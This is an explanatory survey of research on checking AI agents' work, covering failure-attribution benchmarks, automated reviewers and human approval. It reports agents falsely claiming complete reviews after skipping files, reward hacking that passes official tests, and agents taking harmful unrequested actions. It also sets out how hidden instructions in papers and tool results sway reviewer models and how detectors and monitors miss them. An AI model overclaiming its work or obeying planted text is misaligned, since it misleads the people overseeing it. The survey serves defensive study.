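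Rahman and colleagues built their benchmark, TRAVERSE, to test both abilities. It contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any solution. The annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

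Six models then read each run and gave the number of the first mistaken step, or −1 if they found no mistake. Both scores come from this answer, so a model that picks the wrong step in a failed run (one where the annotators marked a mistake) gets no credit for locating the mistake but full credit for detecting the failure. In the table, the shares of correct runs that were flagged are approximate values calculated from the published precision and recall.

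| Judge | First mistake located, software | First mistake located, computer use | Software runs flagged: failed / correct | Computer-use runs flagged: failed / correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% / 48% | 97% / 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% / 34% | 93% / 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% / 17% | 92% / 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% / 55% | 98% / 79% |
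| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% / 39% | 92% / 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% / 54% | 84% / 62% |

No judge located the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The best judges came within three steps of it about half the time. They did better on 38 failed runs in biological data analysis, where GPT-5.5 located 63% of the first mistakes, but half of those runs had fewer than ten steps.

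Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The best F1 scores for detection were 69.9% on software tasks (GPT-5.5) and 88.2% on computer use (Claude Opus 4.6). Half of the software runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score about 68% and 86%, only about two points lower.

The models also make different kinds of errors. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught most failures but flagged more than half of the correct runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms but missed two thirds of the failures. On computer-use tasks, however, Opus flagged half of the correct runs, so a model's bias on one kind of task may not hold for another.

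By the acceptance formula, GPT-5.5's approval of a software run multiplies the odds that the run is correct by about 2.5, while Opus's approval multiplies them by only 1.2. If 70% of an agent's runs are correct before review, 85% of those GPT-5.5 approves are correct, compared with 74% of those Opus approves. On computer-use tasks, GPT-5.5's approval multiplies the odds by about nine, but it approves only one in five correct runs.

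Newer models have since replaced several of these judges and may do better, but one comparison gives little reason to expect a large improvement from general progress alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave judges 311 runs of a text game, each with one planted error in 30 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 located the error in 57.2% of the runs, and GPT-4.1, a much older model, in 58.8%. The test is narrow because it covers only planted errors in a single game.

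### Why judges blame later steps

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, kept 102 failures from a pool of 500 coding runs, each with a clear task description and exactly one failing test. Annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each. To check these labels, they corrected the marked step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue from there, and it completed the task every time. The labelled steps clearly mattered, though another correction might also have saved those runs.

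Their diagnostic system gives a model the failing test and its error message, which the model uses to make a first guess about the cause. The system also hides about 95% of the tool outputs, leaving mainly code changes and messages with words such as "error", but the model can open any hidden output. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 located the decisive error in 52.0% of the runs, compared with 24.5% when it received the whole run at once. A final reviewer would normally have less information, since it doesn't know in advance that the run failed or which test failed.

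Decisive errors tend to come early in a run, but the system was much worse at locating early errors than those in the middle. Across the models tested, it located only 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those in the middle. When it was wrong, it chose a later step in 81% of cases, 14.5 steps too late on average. Wang, Xie and Huo suggest that a model can recognize an error in the middle by comparing the sound steps before it with the faulty ones after it. When the error comes early, nearly the whole run follows from it, so there may be no visible change from good work to bad.

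*SIRCA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in runs by teams of agents. Existing methods often found a step that passed the error on but not the one that introduced it. On the shorter runs in the paper's test, their accuracy rose by an average of 22 percentage points when answers one step away from the right one were also counted as correct. Agents themselves have trouble with errors that leave no visible sign. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

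Errors are even harder to find in very long runs. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly prices as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget, but the lodging total stayed wrong until the end. The best of five existing methods located the original error in 13.2% of the runs. A new method, which looks up the instruction behind each suspicious step to see whether the error was already there, reached 24.1%. All the methods used the same inexpensive model, so a stronger model might do better.

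People don't always agree on the answer either. When several people annotated the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Some of the judges' poor results may therefore reflect failures without one clear starting point. It is best to start from the step a reviewer names and check earlier steps too. If a reviewer blames the line about Cedar in the owner's table, the owner could correct that line and still leave the agent working from last year's price list.

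### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a model, Scout, to label each step of a run as correct or wrong. Scout has 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen 3.5-397B, one of the six judges. They first trained Scout to imitate explanations that Gemini 3 Flash had written for the human labels on 1,904 runs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Scout for reaching the right labels by itself.

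The choice of reward mattered because most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward is the average of the two, a model can get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 by labelling every step correct. In a run with 27 correct steps and three wrong ones, a model that is just learning to find mistakes might catch one of the three and wrongly flag nine correct steps. Its R_c is then 0.67 and its R_i is 0.33, so its average is also 0.5, no higher than if it had labelled every step correct.

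Multiplying the two numbers solves this. The model that looks for mistakes now gets 0.22, while labelling every step correct, or every step wrong, gets zero. But the product is also zero until the model catches at least one mistake, which gives it nothing to learn from at first. Rahman and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward for judging the whole run correctly. On a failed run, the total is

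r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × v

where v is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. On a correct run there are no wrong steps to catch, so in place of the product the model scores 1 if it labels every step correct and 0 if it doesn't.

Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the large judges on runs kept out of its training. It could also locate mistakes in biological data analysis, although it had trained only on software and computer-use runs. This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to be large to learn to locate mistakes.

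Scout is also the verifier described earlier that raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2% by choosing among attempts. The lower figure is Claude Opus 4.6's success rate with a single attempt. A stricter comparison is with other models choosing from the same attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 80.9%, so Scout's lead over the better of them is about five of the 89 tasks. Choosing is also easier than accepting or rejecting a single run, because the verifier only has to rank the attempts at one task, not decide whether the best of them is good enough.

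Xu and Gao give a reason to be careful with trained judges. They trained two small models on labels from the text game, and both located almost every planted error. However, the agent's recorded reasoning in those runs stopped right after the error, and the models had learned to rely on this. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the two models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Judges without this training lost at most nine points.

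Scout learned from mistakes that agents made naturally, so it could not have picked up this shortcut, and its success in an unfamiliar field suggests a more general skill. But most of its training and test runs came from the same few agents, so a company with a different agent should label some of its own runs and test Scout on them before relying on it.

### Reviewers that run their own checks

The judges so far only read a record of the run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a reviewer that also opens the files the agent left and runs programs on them. One model first breaks the run into separate claims. Another lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't reduce the goal to something easier, such as passing the tests it was given. A critic then looks for ways the work could pass every planned check and still be wrong, or fail one and still be right. Other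 models propose the checks, run them and review the evidence.

An ordinary program, not a model, combines the results into a verdict on a scale from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts in the work's favour, and the program needs conclusive evidence to return "refuted". In the cardboard box example, one requirement might be that all prices are current. The reviewer would then have to look for the newest price list in the folder, even though the agent doesn't mention in its report that there are two lists.

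The researchers tested this on five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The choice mattered for the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The reviewer chose correctly on 30 of these, compared with 24 for the same model when it only read the transcripts. The scoring may have helped the reviewer a little, because a choice counted as correct if any of the top-ranked attempts had succeeded, and a handful of possible verdicts probably produces more ties than a fine-grained score.

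A reviewer that runs checks can also expose faulty work that the official tests accept. One task was to write fast code that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, along with a vector that satisfies a stated equation. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one matrix of each size. The reviewer tried 4,083 arrays and found one for which the accepted program returned a vector that violated the equation. The paper calls this reward hacking, which may be too harsh for a rounding error that appeared with numbers around 10²³. Still, the agent's own stress test had revealed a failure of this kind, and the agent delivered the code unchanged.

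The reviewer made six wrong choices despite running checks. In two cases, it accepted failed work because it compared the result with files the agent had changed. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. One of those attempts had imported a basic Python module missing from the task's list of permitted libraries. In the last two, the reviewer could not run the decisive checks. A stronger model corrected some errors on other attempts but repeated the mistakes about what to trust and how literally to read the task.

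This kind of review is also slow. Reviewing an attempt took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three. When the same system gave an agent feedback during its work, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but needed roughly ten times as long. The agent without feedback did not get that extra time, so some of the gain may come from working longer.

### A reviewer that prefers to stay silent

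*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer of this more active kind, which OpenAI uses on a large scale to check pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). It can search the whole repository and run code, while earlier systems usually saw only the changed lines. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

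The team deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, meaning that it would rather miss some bugs than post many unjustified comments. Developers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. By the team's rule, a comment is worth posting when its expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. A warning about a bug that would waste ten hours is worth posting if it has at least a 14% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only one hour, the chance has to be above 75%. A good reviewer should therefore require less confidence to report a serious problem than a minor one.

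By October 2025 the system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures give some indication of how useful the comments are, but very little of how many bugs the reviewer misses. The reviewer posted nothing on 64% of the Codex changes, and the figures don't show how many of those contained bugs. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need later fixes, which is encouraging, though they give no number. They also tested the reviewer on known bugs and found that when it had less time to think, its recall dropped faster on model-written code than on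 human-written code. The test could include only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed.

In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) explained that the reviewer and the code generator are the same model, so they may share errors. She also said that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge whether a comment is right. She had once dismissed a comment on her own code, then investigated for an hour before finding that it was correct. People had already begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe.

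Relying on this reviewer to decide whether to accept work would be a misuse of it. OpenAI tuned it to avoid bothering developers with false alarms, but anyone who accepts work because a review found no problems cares most about missed errors. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses in training, tolerating more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

### Reviews that skip part of the work

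A reviewer that opens files is itself an agent, and it may report work it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. Every set of files was small enough for each model to read in full.

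In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 28% it did not mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model.

The researchers had planted defects in each task. Agents that left files unread but claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects (77%), but their users knew that something remained to be checked.

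In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to divide the work among sub-agents led to more complete reviews. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete did not disclose that they were incomplete. The exact rates may not apply to ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus.

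This problem is fairly simple to fix, because the software that runs the reviewer records every file the reviewer opens. A short program can compare that record with the list of files in the folder and reject any review that skipped one. For the owner's task, the program would show whether the reviewer had opened Cedar's current price list, without relying on the review itself, but not whether the reviewer had understood the list.

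## Injected instructions and the reviewer that reads them

A reviewer that opens every file in the owner's folder will open the one with the planted sentence about Alder's "new" bank account. An outsider can also plant text aimed at the reviewer, such as a claim that the owner has already confirmed the change.

Injected instructions work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of words. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) explains that the model can't tell instructions from data by position alone. Injected instructions may ask for a harmful action, such as sending money, or for an unrelated task, or they may change how the model does the user's task. The last is the main danger for a reviewer, because its whole task is to reach a verdict.

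### The exposure dilemma

The reviewer can recognize the fraud only by tracing where the account number came from, so it has good reason to read the planted document. But the text that misled the agent may mislead the reviewer too, especially if both are the same model. Reading only the report would avoid that risk, but the reviewer would then have no way to discover the fraud.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

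The most direct evidence of what planted text does to a reviewer model comes from scientific peer review. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden commands such as "positive review only" in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review), according to The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review*. Smithsonian magazine reported that one co-author defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

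Such commands have since turned up in published papers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a study that contained one, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). In August 2026 Techdirt wrote about a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI models in US court filings and hid more after the first ones were discovered.

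Early measurements of the effect disagree widely. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance to 100%. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found an average gain of about 0.35 points over 1,441 papers. One reason is that some reviewers were already so lenient that hidden instructions could raise their ratings very little, which also makes their approval weak evidence of a paper's quality. Many of Keuper's models leaned towards acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway, and in *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o gave two papers average scores of 8.3 and 8 before anyone added a hidden prompt.

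Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, dealt with this by looking only at papers a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. They tested 12 models on 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences. With Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, a hidden instruction raised roughly 70% of the low-scored papers to 8 or more. With GPT-5.4, it raised under 2%. GPT-5.4 is a stricter reviewer, so its low-scored papers may have needed a larger increase to reach 8. But counting increases of any size, the instruction raised scores for about three quarters of the papers with Gemini and a tenth with GPT-5.4, so most of the difference seems to be real.

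Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted text in 50 rejected papers and ran them through four review systems. A separate model estimated a score from each review, and the average score rose by 0.70 to 2.42 points, depending on the system. The system with the smallest rise noticed the planted text in 8 of the 50 papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation, so its average combines severe penalties with large gains.

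The system with the next smallest rise, 0.72 points, has a final reviewer that reads the other reviewers' reports and never sees the planted text. Teo and colleagues think this may have helped. But the scores the system itself assigned still rose by 1.32 points, perhaps because the reports the final reviewer read were already too favourable.

The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid an instruction in every submission that told any model to use two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading models did so more than 80% of the time in the organisers' trials. The organisers used the phrases to catch 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers. A model that does not follow an instruction to praise a paper may still follow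 one that looks harmless, though these trials differ too much from those of Li and colleagues to establish this.

NeurIPS, another conference, also hid prompts in papers to catch AI-generated reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a human reviewer, noticed the hidden text in a paper and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. He couldn't tell from the first paper alone who had added the text, and therefore whether it was misconduct.

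Authors can also sway a reviewer model without giving it any instructions, and a defence that looks for planted commands won't detect this. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording the abstract without changing the science raised ratings by up to 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

### Scanning content before the agent reads it

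The simplest defence to install is a detector, a small model that screens each tool result before the agent sees it. If the detector flags a result, the system drops it or stops the task. The detector requires no change to the agent, but it guarantees nothing about the results it misses.

Liu tested fifteen detectors, plus two general-purpose models that judged each tool result in light of the user's request. The table shows how much planted text five of them caught when Liu set each to flag 1% of harmless content. The AgentDojo and τ-bench data are outputs from an agent's tools, while BIPIA consists of emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

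| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would have picked PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard recognized them no more often than attacks it had never seen. Detection depended on whether the training examples had the same form as the content being screened. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on agent-style inputs that shared no data with either benchmark.

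Injected instructions for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. No detector caught more than 39% of them, except PIGuard on the benchmark it had already been exposed to.

False alarms can make a detector unusable. At its standard setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, including a message that a password had been updated, and would have stopped 60% of the tasks. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, an agent that reads 50 harmless tool results has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), if false alarms are independent.

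Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a milder version of this defence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the scanner flags a tool result as suspicious, it passes the result on to the agent with a warning. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the defence works only if the agent acts on the warning.

Software can also check a document for hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with the text that a model would extract, and treating any mismatch as suspicious. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written reviews, describes a tool called PhantomLint that does this. The check would have exposed many of the commands in research papers, but it wouldn't help the owner if the false account number were visible on the page.

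### Marking evidence as untrusted

Another approach, called spotlighting, lets the reviewer read everything but labels outside content as data. The reviewer keeps access to the evidence, so spotlighting would resolve the dilemma if models always treated that content as data.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested this with two small open models. Without a defence, they followed planted instructions in 67% and 86% of attacks. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 65% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Spotlighting combined with a detector reduced it to 12% and 0%. These figures don't separate the effect of spotlighting from that of the detector, and the attacks were fixed in advance.

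The same experiment included a program outside the model that compared each proposed action with what the task required. The models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, but the program let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. Injected text can't persuade such a program, so its protection depends on its rules. In a separate comparison, a naive version let through 18 of 33 attack variants, a hardened one 6, and the strictest one 1.

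### Hiding tool results from the reviewer

Claude Code's *auto mode* has a reviewer model that decides whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without tool results or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask for this. Planted text can reach the reviewer only through the actions the agent proposes.

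However, the reviewer can't check where the agent got its information. When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection. In the owner's case, the reviewer would see a request to pay Alder and a transfer of the right amount. Unless the owner had mentioned the account number herself, the reviewer would have little basis for flagging the transfer.

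OpenAI made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer model receives relevant tool results along with the conversation and can look up missing facts itself. It could therefore find out where an account number came from, but it would also read anything an outsider had planted alongside it.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases in three categories: running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data to outsiders. Across all categories, which also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, it denied 90.2%. They consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. They also report that people and AI systems searching for weaknesses found ways to mislead the reviewer, and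 they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. Each company wrote its own test cases, so the figures can't show which choice is safer.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, relies less on a model's judgement. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model extracts values from the documents but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

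The guarantee is that planted text can't add a step to the plan. It can still change a value or decide which of the planned branches the program takes. If the owner's plan is to read the documents, compile a table and pay Alder, no sentence in a document can make the agent forward Birch's quote to Cedar. But the false account number is a value, so the agent would still use it in the payment. To prevent that, someone has to write a rule that account numbers may come only from the owner's records. The labels make such a rule enforceable.

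A reviewer's verdict is also computed from untrusted text. A design like CaMeL can prevent a misled reviewer from doing anything beyond returning the wrong verdict, but it can't ensure that the verdict is correct.

The drawback is that the first model must plan without seeing what the tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

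They also showed that the guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. In their example, one agent read a database containing a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent copied the result into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent applicants' data to an outsider. The same could happen between an agent and its reviewer if the software pastes the agent's report into the reviewer's instructions.

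They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and never with the separate channels. Separating the channels lowered task success by another 3.2 points on the benchmark of professional tasks. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model.

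### What a perfect score on a fixed test set means

That caution applies to the best-known result in this field. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten tries at each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

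Most of this difference came from the agents themselves. With no reviewer or other added safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. The test also excluded the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

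If the 720 tries are independent, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten tries at each scenario are probably not independent of each other. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. Both limits hold only for attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test.

An adversary can try many attacks on his own copy of the product, discard the failures and use one that works. If each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 500 will work. A fixed test set measures how often a given collection of attacks works, but the user's safety depends on how hard it is to find one that works. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for it. Liu likewise describes the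 detection rates in the table above as upper bounds, because an attacker who knows the detector would lower them.

Defences look worse when testers search for their failures. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions to find actions that auto mode's reviewer would wrongly allow. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond known examples. Anthropic notes that the attacks were built to make the reviewer fail, so 7% isn't its miss rate in ordinary use.

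Simon Willison, the programmer who proposed the two-model pattern behind CaMeL in 2023, welcomed Anthropic's results but asked for more independent confirmation. Weeks later, an independent researcher got past auto mode. Willison (2026) had already written in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he wanted to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if the agents misbehaved. For the owner, that could mean a payment tool that accepts only the accounts she has entered herself. The tool would then reject the planted number even if both the agent and the reviewer had accepted it.

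## People as the last check

The owner could have her agent ask before every payment, or she could read its report herself before acting on it. Either way, a person makes the last check. Someone who approves an action can still stop it but sees only that one step, while reviewing finished work lets them look at all of it, but only after the agent has acted.

### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published an experiment comparing the mode's reviewer model with people. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did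 no damage.)

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. People who face a long series of prompts stop paying attention to them, which engineers call *approval fatigue*.

The testers' miss rate in the acceptance formula was 86.4%. Even if they never refused a harmless command, their approval would multiply the odds that a command is safe by only 1.16 (1/0.864). After 50 prompts, the factor would be about 1.05.

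Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. With nothing of their own at risk, they may have approved commands that would alarm them at work. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. In earlier tests, however, the reviewer model rarely blocked harmless actions.

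Data from ordinary use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, which is stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they do push back when they have something worth reading, although many of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger.

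Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures don't measure how common such harm is overall, because the sample contains only flagged sessions.

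### Why some prompts work better

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. Their approval therefore multiplied the odds that an action was within the request by about 2.3.

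Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and there were only 18 of them. But the two experiments also measured different things. Anthropic's commands were dangerous, while some of Yan's participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to add. 88% of Yan's participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which few people would consider a failure of oversight.

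Fewer prompts did not help in this short session. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 54% of the overreach. A third group first set a rule to always allow, never allow or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

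Most prompts in real products give the user less information than Yan's did. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of that study's 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

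Software practitioners describe the same habits. In a survey of 115 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 34% figure is too low, because people were reporting on themselves. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention if the prompt makes clear what the action will do.

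### Reviewing finished work

A person who can see the finished work has more evidence to judge it by, but may still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

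In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than trust the checks, such as running the code or asking the agent to check it. But only 35 produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't recognize it. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

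Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, people reviewing good agents would tend to be less attentive, because those agents rarely fail visibly. Detection also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% depends as much on the choice of defects as on the people reviewing them.

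Better displays of an agent's work may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, with twelve participants each, of people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. The last study tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

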